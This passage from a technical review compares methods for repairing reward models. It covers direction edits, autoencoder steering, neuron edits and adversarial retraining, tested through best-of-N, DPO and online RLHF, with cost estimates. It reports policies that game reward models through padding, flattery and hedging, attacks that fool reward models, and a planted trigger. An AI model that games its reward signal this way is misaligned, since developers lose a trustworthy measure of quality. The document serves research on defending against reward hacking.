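Fein and colleagues expected this increase. The newer models penalise padding in maths solutions, so removing that penalty raises the scores of long responses. The probe has the same effect on the new dataset, where it is not always an improvement. AllenAI-Llama-8B penalised padded maths solutions but already scored longer responses higher on RewardBench2, so removing the penalty strengthened the correlation between length and score there. That correlation could be justified if the longer responses were better, but the model's accuracy on the benchmark fell slightly,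 so there is no sign of a benefit.

The hedging probe also keeps its effect on ordinary text. Fein and colleagues built it from short templates and tested it on RewardBench2, where the edit changed which response a reward model preferred in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each response in these cases expressed, from 1 to 10. The responses preferred before the edit averaged 2.40, and those preferred after it averaged 3.29. The edit therefore shifts preferences towards hedged responses, as intended, but the ratings do not show whether those responses were better.

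For open-ended writing, the researchers built new probes for AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, rather than relying on the maths probe. They note that the choice of dataset for building a probe matters in such settings. A small Llama model wrote 64 responses to each of 293 prompts, and the probe compared the two longest responses to each prompt with the two shortest. On 512 other prompts, the edit reduced the correlation between length and score among responses to the same prompt from an average size of 0.10 to about 0.04.

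This result shows transfer to new prompts but not to a new dataset, and it does not establish how well the maths probe would have worked. A length probe is easy to rebuild because a program can sort responses by length, but rebuilding a direction for invented citations would require new pairs that someone has checked.

In the same test, Huang and colleagues' regression, which pools responses to all prompts, cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But the comparisons that matter are between responses to the same prompt, and there the average was 0.116, no better than in the unmodified models. For three of the five models, a weak preference for longer responses became a preference for shorter ones. Differences between prompts can bias this regression, and these results suggest that they did.

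### Learned features and other kinds of alteration

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* selects a separate set of 200 sparse autoencoder features for each kind of alteration (paraphrases, added remarks and the planted trigger). The main results apply each set only to the kind it came from, so they do not show whether steering with that set also works on the other kinds. This leaves the question of transfer open, even though a sparse autoencoder's large dictionary of features might seem more likely to cover several patterns than one averaged direction.

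A repair may not reach hacking patterns it was not built from, because a selected feature contributes nothing to the edit on responses where it is inactive. Features that respond to the trigger will not repair paraphrased responses unless paraphrasing activates them too. The researchers found that the trigger acts through a concentrated group of features, while the effects of paraphrasing are spread widely, so a set of features chosen for one is unlikely to work for the other.

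They do report that detection transfers to unseen variants of the same kinds of alteration. On these, a small classifier that recognises altered pairs from autoencoder features still did better than one using raw hidden states. But recognising an altered pair is a different task from ranking it correctly, and a new phrase of praise is much more similar to the old one than a paraphrase is.

The learned correction, fitted on altered factual questions, also improved one reward model on RewardBench2, a benchmark far from that training data. The accuracy of Beaver-7B, which was trained for safety, rose from 27.8% to about 36%. Most prompts in the benchmark have four candidate responses, so Beaver-7B had been doing little better than guessing. The same kind of correction changed the accuracy of the other three reward models by at most 1.3 points. The gain looks more like a weak model learning something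 about good answers than like the repair working on new forms of hacking.

### Training against one attack and testing on others

Tamber and colleagues ran the most systematic transfer test for retraining. They trained separate reward models against different kinds of tampering, then attacked each model with every kind. The table gives the attacks' success rates.

| Training | Character and word damage | HotFlip | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
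|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Rudimentary | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| HotFlip | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Injection | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrase | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training against one attack also gives some protection against similar attacks, but the amount varies. Training against HotFlip gave about three-quarters as much protection against character and word damage as training on that damage did. Training on character and word damage gave only about a quarter as much protection against HotFlip as training against HotFlip did.

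Injection training also lowered the success rate of character and word damage by 8.3 points, although such damage has little in common with injection. It worked better there than PGD training, which perturbs every token's embedding and might seem more general. This benefit may be specific to reward models. In rerankers, which score search results, stronger injection training made models slightly easier to fool with character and word damage.

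The plausible word swaps matter most here because none of the training methods used them. In this attack, a language model proposes replacements that fit the context, so the edited text stays more natural than randomly damaged text. The combined training lowered the attack's success rate only from 99.3% to 97.0% (from 298 to 291 of 300 responses). It also slowed the attack, raising the average number of editing steps from 49 to 83, counting each failed attack as 512 steps.

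Tamber and colleagues argue that tests need a generous attack budget and that smaller budgets make models look more robust than they are. The retrained model might therefore be noticeably harder to fool for a policy that makes only a few changes, but with enough attempts, the unseen attack still works almost every time.

These attacks all change the surface of a text, so they provide little evidence about whether training on invented citations would help with missing caveats. Adv-RM searches more widely, and its retrained models resist new responses from the same search. But Tamber and colleagues point out that the Adv-RM study did not test these models against standard attacks.

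## What happens when a policy optimises against the repaired model

A policy in training keeps changing its answers in response to the reward model's scores, so it can find errors that no fixed set of pairs contains. Tamber and colleagues describe the policy as an adaptive adversary. If a repair leaves one flaw that makes the score easy to raise, the policy may come to exploit it in most of its answers, even if the flaw appeared in only 1% of the benchmark's pairs.

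Benchmark accuracy is an unreliable guide to which reward model will train the best policy. Shinoda and colleagues used several reward models to label training data for a Llama policy. A 70-billion-parameter model had 96.6% accuracy on RewardBench and the unmodified FsfairX had 86.7%, but the resulting policies won 49.6% and 49.7% of their comparisons on AlpacaEval, respectively. Tamber and colleagues found that their most strongly retrained reward model had a worse held-out loss than the ordinary one but trained a better policy.

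### How quality can fall while the score rises

Overoptimisation occurs when a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while the true quality of its answers falls. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, because asking people to rate every stage of training would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels and optimised policies against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Later researchers adopted this set-up to test repairs, because it shows how far a policy can optimise before quality drops.

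An example shows why quality falls instead of levelling off. Suppose a policy's answer has five mistakes. Fixing each mistake adds 1 to both the score and the quality, while adding a paragraph of padding raises the score by 0.3 and lowers the quality by 0.2. The policy gains most by fixing mistakes, so it does that first, and both numbers rise by 5. After that, only padding can raise the score. Ten paragraphs of padding add 3 to the score and take 2 off the quality. A repair that cuts the bonus for padding from 0.3 to 0.05 would slow this decline but not remove the incentive to pad.

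Developers usually limit overoptimisation by maximising

r − β·KL,

where r is the reward and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A larger β keeps the policy closer to that model.

The KL penalty makes it harder to test an edited reward head fairly. For example, removing the hedging direction cut the score gap between good and bad responses in one Skywork model by about three-quarters. With the same β, the penalty would then weigh about four times as much relative to the reward. The policy would change less, and might look less prone to hacking even if every shortcut still worked. A fair test would rescale the scores first, or compare policies that have moved equally far from the starting policy.

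Liu and colleagues did not test HARVE's edited models in RLHF or best-of-N selection, which they list as a limitation. This test is especially important for HARVE because its edits reverse preferences instead of just removing them. If an edited model rewards needless caveats, a policy could learn to add "generally" to more and more sentences. A developer therefore can't infer from HARVE's high scores on its target patterns whether the edited model would train a better policy.

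### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Best-of-N selection puts limited pressure on a reward model because it can only choose among answers that the policy already writes. If an exploit appears in one answer in 10,000, only about 0.6% of pools of 64 answers will contain it, but reinforcement learning could make it common.

Fein and colleagues applied their length probes to pools of 64 answers. On AlpacaEval, the edit had cut the average within-prompt correlation between length and score from 0.10 to 0.04. They compared the answer each edited reward model chose there with the one its unedited version chose. The length-controlled win rate in the table measures a judge model's preference for the edited model's choices, statistically adjusted for length, so 50% means no difference. For the maths questions in GSM8K, the table gives the share of chosen answers that were correct.

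| Reward model | AlpacaEval length correlation, before and after | Length-controlled win rate | GSM8K accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.005 | 54.4% | 32.8% → 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.011 | 46.2% | 71.5% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → 0.087 | 51.5% | 68.3% → 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → 0.032 | 51.7% | 71.9% → 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → 0.041 | 51.8% | 65.8% → 65.7% |

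The edit improved the length-controlled win rate for four of the five models, but the three Skywork models gained less than two points each. AllenAI-Llama-8B became significantly worse, even though its length correlation moved close to zero. It was the only model that had favoured shorter answers within a prompt. Either that preference was useful, or the length direction carried other information about quality.

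Average accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole gain came from DeBERTa, which chose a correct answer for about 29 more of the 807 questions. The other four models changed by no more than two questions each. Their choices had depended very little on length before the edit, so it had almost nothing to correct. Because these questions have known answers, this is one of the few policy-level results that do not rely on a judge model.

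Huang and colleagues' regression did worse in the same tests. It lowered average GSM8K accuracy to 61.2%, and AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 3.6 points. Its average length-controlled win rate was 49.7%, compared with 51.1% for the probes. This is probably because its pooling can introduce a length preference within a prompt.

Fein and colleagues report results for only one pool size. Testing larger pools would have shown whether the edited models also delay the point at which more selection starts to lower quality.

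### Training on labels from an edited reward model

DPO goes further than best-of-N because it changes the policy's weights. Shinoda and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it on labels from reward models with and without CIRM, their edit to selected neurons. The table shows the results for Llama with labels from GRM-Gemma2. For AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4-turbo compared the policy's answers with GPT-4-turbo's own. For MT-Bench, GPT-4o scored the policy's answers from 1 to 10.

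| Labels | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Average length in characters | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 26.09% | 32.06% | 1,968 | 7.34 |
| Unmodified GRM | 37.53% | 47.47% | 2,193 | 7.45 |
| Length penalty | 44.49% | 40.18% | 1,571 | 7.29 |
| Regression | 39.77% | 47.59% | 2,119 | 7.58 |
| CIRM | 41.89% | 50.13% | 2,201 | 7.53 |

CIRM improved both win rates. The length penalty raised the length-controlled rate by 7.0 points, more than CIRM's 4.4, but lowered the plain rate by 7.3. Choosing between them therefore depends partly on which win rate is more trustworthy. The plain rate includes any preference the judge has for long answers. The length-controlled rate adjusts for that preference, but Fein and colleagues point out that the adjustment is based on all the prompts together and may be wrong for individual ones.

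The length penalty was meant to stop the policy from padding its answers, but it probably overcorrected. After DPO on the length-penalised labels, the policy wrote answers a fifth shorter than the original Llama's and scored slightly lower on MT-Bench.

The pattern is weaker across all four combinations of policy and reward model. On average, CIRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.2 points and the plain win rate by 1.4, while the length penalty raised the length-controlled rate by 5.4 and lowered the plain rate by 5.3. With Gemma and labels from GRM-Gemma2, CIRM lowered the plain win rate from 57.24% to 56.62% and the MT-Bench score from 8.01 to 7.89, although Shinoda and colleagues say that it consistently improves alignment without trade-offs. These losses are small, as are several of the gains.

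CIRM's policies also wrote answers of almost the same length as policies trained on unmodified labels did, with an average difference of less than 1% across the four combinations. If the labels improved, the improvement probably had little to do with length.

This experiment put no optimisation pressure on the reward model after the initial labelling. Every label came from five answers that earlier researchers had already generated, and the reward model never scored anything the policy wrote during training. DPO could pass on a bias visible in those answers, but the policy could not search for new errors in the reward model and learn from its scores.

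### Training a policy online against a retrained reward model

In online RLHF, the reward model scores the policy's new answers throughout training. Bukharin and colleagues used this setup to test Adv-RM, which retrains a reward model on responses that an attacking policy found. Their synthetic test follows Gao and colleagues' design, with a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as the gold standard and 8-billion-parameter models for the policy and the reward model.

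With an ordinary reward model, the policy's gold score peaked after about 50 training steps and then fell. Policies trained against the Adv-RM reward models ended with a higher gold score, showed little sign of reward hacking and were less prone to writing longer answers. Their best gold score during training was only slightly higher than with the ordinary reward model, so the retraining mainly prevented the later decline.

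A second experiment used human preference data and scored the policies' answers to 128 held-out prompts with Llama 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and the same Nemotron reward model. Policies trained against Adv-RM kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary reward model. RRM, the method that adds off-topic answers to the training pairs, also performed well, but its training was less stable.

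Adv-RM's longer safe period is useful because, outside a synthetic test, developers have no gold score to show when to stop. A developer who already knew when to stop would gain little from Adv-RM. The main weakness of the evidence is that the Nemotron judge can itself reward gibberish. A policy that learned an error shared by both reward models would still appear to be improving, although the two language-model judges in the second experiment partly check for this.

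Ordinary overoptimisation also seems to produce milder errors than Adv-RM's attacks. As a baseline for those attacks, Bukharin and colleagues optimised ordinary policies for three times as long as was best for quality. Across three published reward models, human judges agreed that the reward model had scored the worse answer higher in 18% to 24% of these cases, compared with 79% to 100% for Adv-RM's attacks. The researchers describe many of the overoptimised answers as good apart from minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Training on Adv-RM's much stranger responses still made RLHF more stable, which is encouraging, but this does not show that the retrained models would resist a subtle error such as an invented court case.

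Tamber and colleagues ran online RLHF with reward models they had trained against several kinds of text damage. The policies were Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and each reward model started from the same Llama model as its policy. The researchers put the rewards on a common scale before training and tried β values of 0.01 and 0.02.

Policies trained against the adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to their starting models, measured by KL per token. Gemini 3 Flash then compared the 8-billion-parameter policies' answers to 1,774 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. The table gives the results for the medium training strength.

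| Comparison | β | Preferred the policy named first | Tied | Preferred the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training against ordinary reward model | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Adversarial training against ordinary reward model | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| Ordinary reward model against no RLHF | 0.01 | 55.5% | 5.3% | 39.2% |
| Ordinary reward model against no RLHF | 0.02 | 52.5% | 7.3% | 40.3% |

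The judge preferred the policies from adversarially trained reward models by 3.7 and 6.2 points. Both differences are statistically significant. The high training strength gave similar results.

Tamber and colleagues interpret less drift and better answers as a reduction in reward hacking. That is plausible, but the retrained reward models may simply have given a better training signal from the start, which fits the results at least as well. With the ordinary reward model, the policy did better against the starting model at the weaker KL penalty, where it was freer to optimise, so training had probably not reached the point where further optimisation lowers quality. Adversarial training also helped more at the stronger penalty, whereas protection against overoptimisation should matter most when the policy is freer.

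Tracking the judge's verdict throughout training, as in Adv-RM's curves, would help separate these explanations, but Tamber and colleagues plot only reward and KL over time. Less drift is weak evidence on its own, because a policy can also stay near its starting model when there are few ways of any kind to increase the reward.

Neither study trained a policy against an edited reward head, so the results do not show whether retraining works better than editing when a policy optimises against the repaired model. A direct comparison would start from one flawed reward model, edit one copy and fine-tune another on the same examples, and then train policies against both well past the usual stopping point.

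### When one shortcut replaces another

A policy that can no longer gain from one shortcut may turn to another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They argue that after a feature is removed from the reward, optimisation still pushes the policy to score highly, but now through other features that correlate with the removed one.

Even uncorrelated features can produce the effect. Suppose a policy can change the quality, length and flattery of its answers, and a reward model gives these weights of 2, 2 and 1. If the policy can move a total distance of 3 from its starting point, it gains most by increasing them by 2, 2 and 1, since √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. If the weight on length is then set to zero, the best changes of the same total size are about 2.68, 0 and 1.34. The increase in flattery is now about a third larger, although its weight is still 1.

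Quality has also risen by a third, so a shift towards another shortcut does not mean the repair has failed. Its success depends on how the benefit of the extra quality compares with the harm from the extra flattery.

The result also depends on how developers limit the policy. If they penalise movement away from the starting policy at a fixed rate, instead of fixing the total distance, removing the reward for length need not increase flattery. But many training algorithms divide the scores by their spread. When length stops contributing to the score, the spread shrinks and the remaining differences count for more, which restores some of the pressure to flatter.

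Correlated features make substitution more likely. Suppose flattering answers are on average 100 characters shorter than other answers. A length penalty of 0.001 per character would give them an average advantage of 0.1 points. A policy trained with this penalty could become both more concise and more flattering, and the repair would still pass a test that measured only length.

Lamparth and colleagues also found that, in their language-model example, the policy's confidence and accuracy changed during RLHF when training included a penalty meant to reduce a single bias. When they set the penalty's weight to zero and kept the rest of RLHF, both stayed at the starting model's level, so they conclude that the penalty caused the change. This control is important because RLHF can alter a policy's confidence for many other reasons.

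The researchers point out that a successful repair, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection that lowers quality can all produce the same scores on a fixed test set. They surveyed published methods for reducing bias in preference learning and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out the last two. The best-of-64 and DPO experiments do not rule them out either, because they measure length and overall preference but not whether the chosen answers, or those from the newly trained model, contain more flattery, unsupported confidence or other known biases.

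Retraining has the same weakness in principle. Training on a wider set of adversarial examples may remove more shortcuts at once, but a policy can still exploit any that the examples miss.

### Repairing the reward model in rounds

If each repair can expose a new weakness, developers may need to repair the reward model repeatedly. In each round, they would train a policy against the current reward model, look for answers that the model overrates, and repair it.

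Adv-RM's rounds of attack and retraining are a version of this loop. The attack stopped working after two rounds. Policies trained against the resulting reward models also did best at that point, and further rounds brought little gain.

The loop ended when one kind of search stopped finding errors, so the reward model may still have errors that this search missed. The search cannot find errors that both of its reward models share. The same Nemotron reward model also judged how policy quality changed over the rounds, which adds to this problem. A stricter test would use a new kind of attack, or a policy trained for much longer, to search the final model for errors.

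Liu and colleagues and Fein and colleagues each tested a single round of editing. Their methods could in principle run in a loop, but the algebra suggests one precaution. Suppose an edit at α = 1 has removed the hacking direction v₁, so that the edited head w₁ satisfies w₁·v₁ = 0. A policy then finds another pattern, with direction v₂, and a second edit removes that:

w₂ = w₁ − (w₁·v₂)v₂.

The effect on the earlier pattern is

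w₂·v₁ = −(w₁·v₂)(v₁·v₂).

Suppose one edit removes the direction v₁ from the reward head, leaving w₁, and a second edit then removes the unit direction v₂. The new head's weight on v₁ is −(w₁·v₂)(v₁·v₂), which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular or w₁ already gave v₂ no weight. If w₁·v₂ = 1 and v₁·v₂ = 0.5, the weight is −0.5. The new head therefore penalises a pattern that the first edit had made neutral, and a policy could exploit this by doing the opposite.

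To avoid this, developers can keep a record of every direction they have found, go back to the original head and remove their whole span from it at once. HARVE does this for patterns that it targets together. Adv-RM similarly keeps the earlier adversarial pairs and trains each new reward model from scratch.

Removing more directions may also remove more of what the reward model gets right, because the directions can overlap with good qualities. If each round removed a direction with a cosine of 0.24 to the current head, the average in HARVE, the head would retain about 55% of its original squared length after ten rounds at α = 1. This loss would do no harm if everything removed were error.

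Fein and colleagues' combined edit, which removed several bias directions together, lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 by only 0.8 points, from 70.1% to 69.3%. In Skywork-Llama-8B, however, the average score gap between good and bad responses fell from 20.2 to 5.0. The model still ranked most responses correctly, but a policy would have a much weaker signal to learn from unless developers rescaled the scores. Rescaling would also amplify any bias that the edit had missed.

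## What each repair costs

One of the main arguments for training-free repairs is that they take less compute than retraining. Liu and colleagues describe fine-tuning as computationally demanding. They give no running times for either repair, but they describe their settings in enough detail for an estimate.

### Computation

HARVE estimates its hacking directions by running the reward model once on each response in the 157 training pairs, which takes 314 forward passes (157 × 2). The 5:1 fine-tuning baseline goes through 942 pairs three times, which takes 5,652 passes (942 × 2 × 3), or 18 times as many, and each pass also needs gradients. A pass with gradients takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass alone in ordinary training, and nearer twice as much with LoRA, because the frozen weights need no gradients of their own. Fine-tuning therefore takes roughly 36 to 54 times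 as much computation as estimating HARVE's directions (18 × 2 and 18 × 3).

Both jobs are still small. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Suppose the reward model has 8 billion parameters, each prompt and its response together fill the baseline's limit of 1,024 tokens, and an Nvidia A100 GPU runs at 40% of its peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second. One forward pass then takes about 0.13 seconds. The first four times in the table are estimates based on these assumptions, counting each pass with gradients as three forward passes. The last is the sum of approximate times that Bukharin and colleagues report.

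| Job | Calculation | Time on one A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating HARVE's directions | 157 × 2 = 314 forward passes | 41 seconds |
| Fine-tuning at 5:1 | 942 × 2 × 3 = 5,652 passes with gradients | 37 minutes |
| Training one sparse autoencoder | 4,000 steps × 4,096 tokens = 16.4 million tokens | 35 minutes |
| CIRM's search for settings | 500 × 2 × 100 = 100,000 forward passes | 3.6 hours |
| One round of Adv-RM | (12 hours × 16 GPUs) + (4 hours × 8 GPUs) | 224 hours |

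Real runs take longer than such estimates because they also load the model and save checkpoints. The closest measured time comes from a larger job, in which Bukharin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model in about four hours on eight A100s, or about 32 GPU-hours. A short LoRA run should take much less, so computing time is a weak reason to prefer an edit.

### Expert time

Both repairs in the HARVE study used the same legal pairs, and preparing them probably cost far more than the computing. Attorneys prepared the gold answers, and law students then checked each pair against six criteria, including whether the gold answer was correct and whether the hacked one had only the intended flaw. Any pair that needed revision went through a second check.

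Liu and colleagues do not report how long this took. If each pair took a person just 15 minutes, the 236 pairs in the training and development sets would have taken 59 hours. The general pairs for fine-tuning did not need this work.

An edit uses fewer of the pairs than retraining does, but it doesn't take much less work to prepare. HARVE needs pairs that the reward model misranks, and nobody can identify them until the model has scored them. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 misranked only 21 of the 79 training pairs from the four target patterns, so the experts had to prepare almost four pairs for each one the edit could use. That ratio will be higher for reward models that make fewer mistakes.

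Most of the expert work went into testing, since 548 of the 784 legal pairs (70%) were in the test set. A developer who discovers a new pattern and follows the same proportions would need about 20 pairs for the repair, 10 for tuning and 70 for the test, whichever repair they chose. But pairs can be reused across reward models. Liu and colleagues used the same 157 for all eight models and recalculated only the directions.

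The amount of labour depends more on the flaw than on the type of repair. Some flaws can be repaired without experts, as Fein and colleagues' hedging templates show.

### Generating pairs automatically

Adv-RM replaces human labelling with computation. In Bukharin and colleagues' set-up, ordinary RLHF takes 32 A100-hours to train the reward model and 192 to train the policy, for a total of 224. Two rounds of Adv-RM raise the total to 672. Of the extra 448 hours, 384 are used to train policies that find overrated responses and 64 to retrain the reward model.

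At about 1,000 new pairs per round, each pair takes around 12 minutes of GPU time (192 hours ÷ 1,000). That is close to the 15 minutes of attorney time assumed for a legal pair, but GPU time is much cheaper. The reported total seems to leave out some of the work. One run of each step already adds up to 672 hours, but the method also needs a second reward model, and the researchers tried three values of λ and four learning rates.

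The pairs are also less reusable than the attorneys' pairs. Attacks on Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model transferred weakly to other reward models, and attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron models. A developer who switches to another reward model would probably have to repeat the search. By contrast, missing elements and hedge stripping were among the worst patterns for all eight models in the HARVE study.

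Crome requires language-model calls instead. Srivastava and colleagues also train two reward models, a plain one to filter the rewritten answers and then the final one. If each needed as much compute as Bukharin and colleagues' reward model, the two would need 64 A100-hours.

Neither method would necessarily remove the need for legal experts. In the HARVE study, GPT-5-mini already wrote the hacked answers, and people checked that the gold answers were right and the hacked ones wrong in the intended way. Automating this check means trusting a model with those judgements. A spot check would take less work than reviewing every pair. Bukharin and colleagues used four annotators and 50 examples per attack method to check whether the overrated responses really were worse.

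### Tuning

HARVE needs a separate edit strength α for each reward model, but searching for it takes little compute because the head is linear. The edited score is w·h − α(Pw)·h, so a developer can store w·h and (Pw)·h for every development response and try any α without running the network again.

Fine-tuning has no such shortcut, since each new learning rate needs another run. Trying five learning rates would take about three hours on the estimate above (5 × 37 minutes). This gives editing a real advantage, though three hours is manageable. The HARVE paper apparently didn't do this search for its fine-tuning baseline.

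Tuning other training-free methods can take more computation than fine-tuning a reward model. To tune CIRM, Shinoda and colleagues chose among seven numbers of neurons for each of five style features, and tried 100 of the 16,807 (7⁵) possible settings. CIRM changes neurons mostly in early layers, so nearly the whole network has to run again for each setting. If every trial scored all 500 validation pairs, the search took 100,000 forward passes, about six to nine times the computation of the 5:1 LoRA run.

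Using a sparse autoencoder adds a separate training job. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* trained one for each reward model and layer it studied. SteerRM avoided this training by downloading a ready-made autoencoder, but that works only for models similar to the one the autoencoder was trained on.

Although the repair itself is training-free, the paraphrased pairs also took a lot of computation to produce. For each pair, the procedure used the reward model's gradients to find influential words and asked GPT-4o to rewrite both responses, for up to 15 rounds. On harmlessness questions, the Llama-based Skywork model initially ranked about 1,431 pairs correctly, and paraphrasing reversed its ranking of 586 of them. The other 845 attempts failed after 30 rewrites each, about 25,000 in total.

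### Access and running cost

| Repair | Access required | Extra work for each score |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty or regression | Scores and response lengths | Almost none |
| Head editing | Last hidden states and the weights of a linear head | None |
| CIRM | Neuron values throughout the network | Replacing selected values |
| Feature steering or residual correction | Hidden states at one layer | Running an autoencoder |
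| LoRA fine-tuning | All weights, with enough memory for gradients | None after merging |
| Training a new reward model | A base model and preference data | None |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that HARVE does not directly apply to closed reward models or to judges that write out a verdict on two responses. If a company provides only scores, the length penalty and the regression still work, but they can correct only features that a program can count.

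Fine-tuning needs at least as much access to the existing model as head editing. Training a replacement needs no access to it, and can produce other kinds of reward model, such as the version of Crome that compares two responses directly. Adv-RM's search uses only the target's scores, so a developer could also use it to look for errors in a closed reward model, but could not then repair that model.

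Head editing adds no computation when the reward model scores responses, but neither do the LoRA baselines in the HARVE paper, because their corrections are merged into the model's weights.

The autoencoder methods add little arithmetic. For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and an autoencoder with 16,384 features, the encoder has about 67 million weights (4,096 × 16,384), less than 1% of an 8-billion-parameter model. Feature steering also needs the decoder, which doubles the number of weights. The software may be a greater inconvenience, since changing values in the middle of the network requires modifying the standard programs for running language models.

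### Undoing and inspecting a repair

A developer can undo a head edit by restoring one vector, which has 4,096 numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. LoRA is also reversible if the developer keeps the correction separate or saves the original model. At rank 16 on all linear layers, the correction has about 42 million numbers, which is still a small file.

Partial changes are easier with an edit than with LoRA. To stop correcting for one pattern, a developer returns to the original head and recalculates the edit from the remaining directions. With LoRA, they would have to retrain without that pattern's pairs. These differences follow from how the methods work.

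There is less evidence on auditability. Liu and colleagues call HARVE interpretable, and its effect on any response's score is exactly −α(Pw)·h. An auditor could use this formula to list the responses whose scores changed most. But the formula does not show what the removed directions represent, and HARVE's directions overlap substantially with its style direction. After fine-tuning, an auditor can also compare old and new scores, but has no simple formula that attributes the change to particular directions.

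Sparse autoencoders can help locate a problem in the text. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* shows examples in which the selected features highlight a planted trigger or an added remark. For paraphrases, the highlighted words are scattered across the response. The method can find some obvious manipulations in these examples, but the paper does not test whether this information helps people spot a harmful repair.

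### Testing after each change

The evidence that every repair needs broad testing is much better. In the same study, the damage from feature steering to the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model varied greatly by subject. The table gives the range over the four versions of the edit.

| Part of RewardBench2 | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 92.0% | 91.6–93.1% |
| Focus | 96.4% | 55.8–59.4% |
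| Maths | 73.2% | 30.6–37.2% |
| Ties | 84.3% | 25.5–30.4% |

A developer repairing a safety problem who tested only safety would have seen nothing wrong. Subtracting a fixed vector from the raw hidden states could do even more damage, in the worst case lowering the same model's overall accuracy from 83.0% to 16.9%. Fine-tuning needs similar checks, since the 3:1 version of RM-Mistral got worse on the Style patterns.

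Head edits take the least computation to retest on a fixed benchmark. Running all 967 test pairs in RewardHackBench through a reward model takes 1,934 forward passes, six times as many as HARVE needs to estimate its directions. But after one run, a developer can save the last hidden states (about 16 megabytes for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model) and use them to score every later version of the head. LoRA changes the hidden states, so each new version has to process every response again, which takes about four minutes by the earlier estimate.

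This saving becomes negligible if the developer also trains a policy against the repaired model, which is the only direct way to find out whether the policy will exploit it. An edited reward model needs this test as much as a fine-tuned one does. One such run took about 192 A100-hours in Bukharin and colleagues' set-up, and the estimated 37 minutes of fine-tuning would add about 0.3% to that compute.
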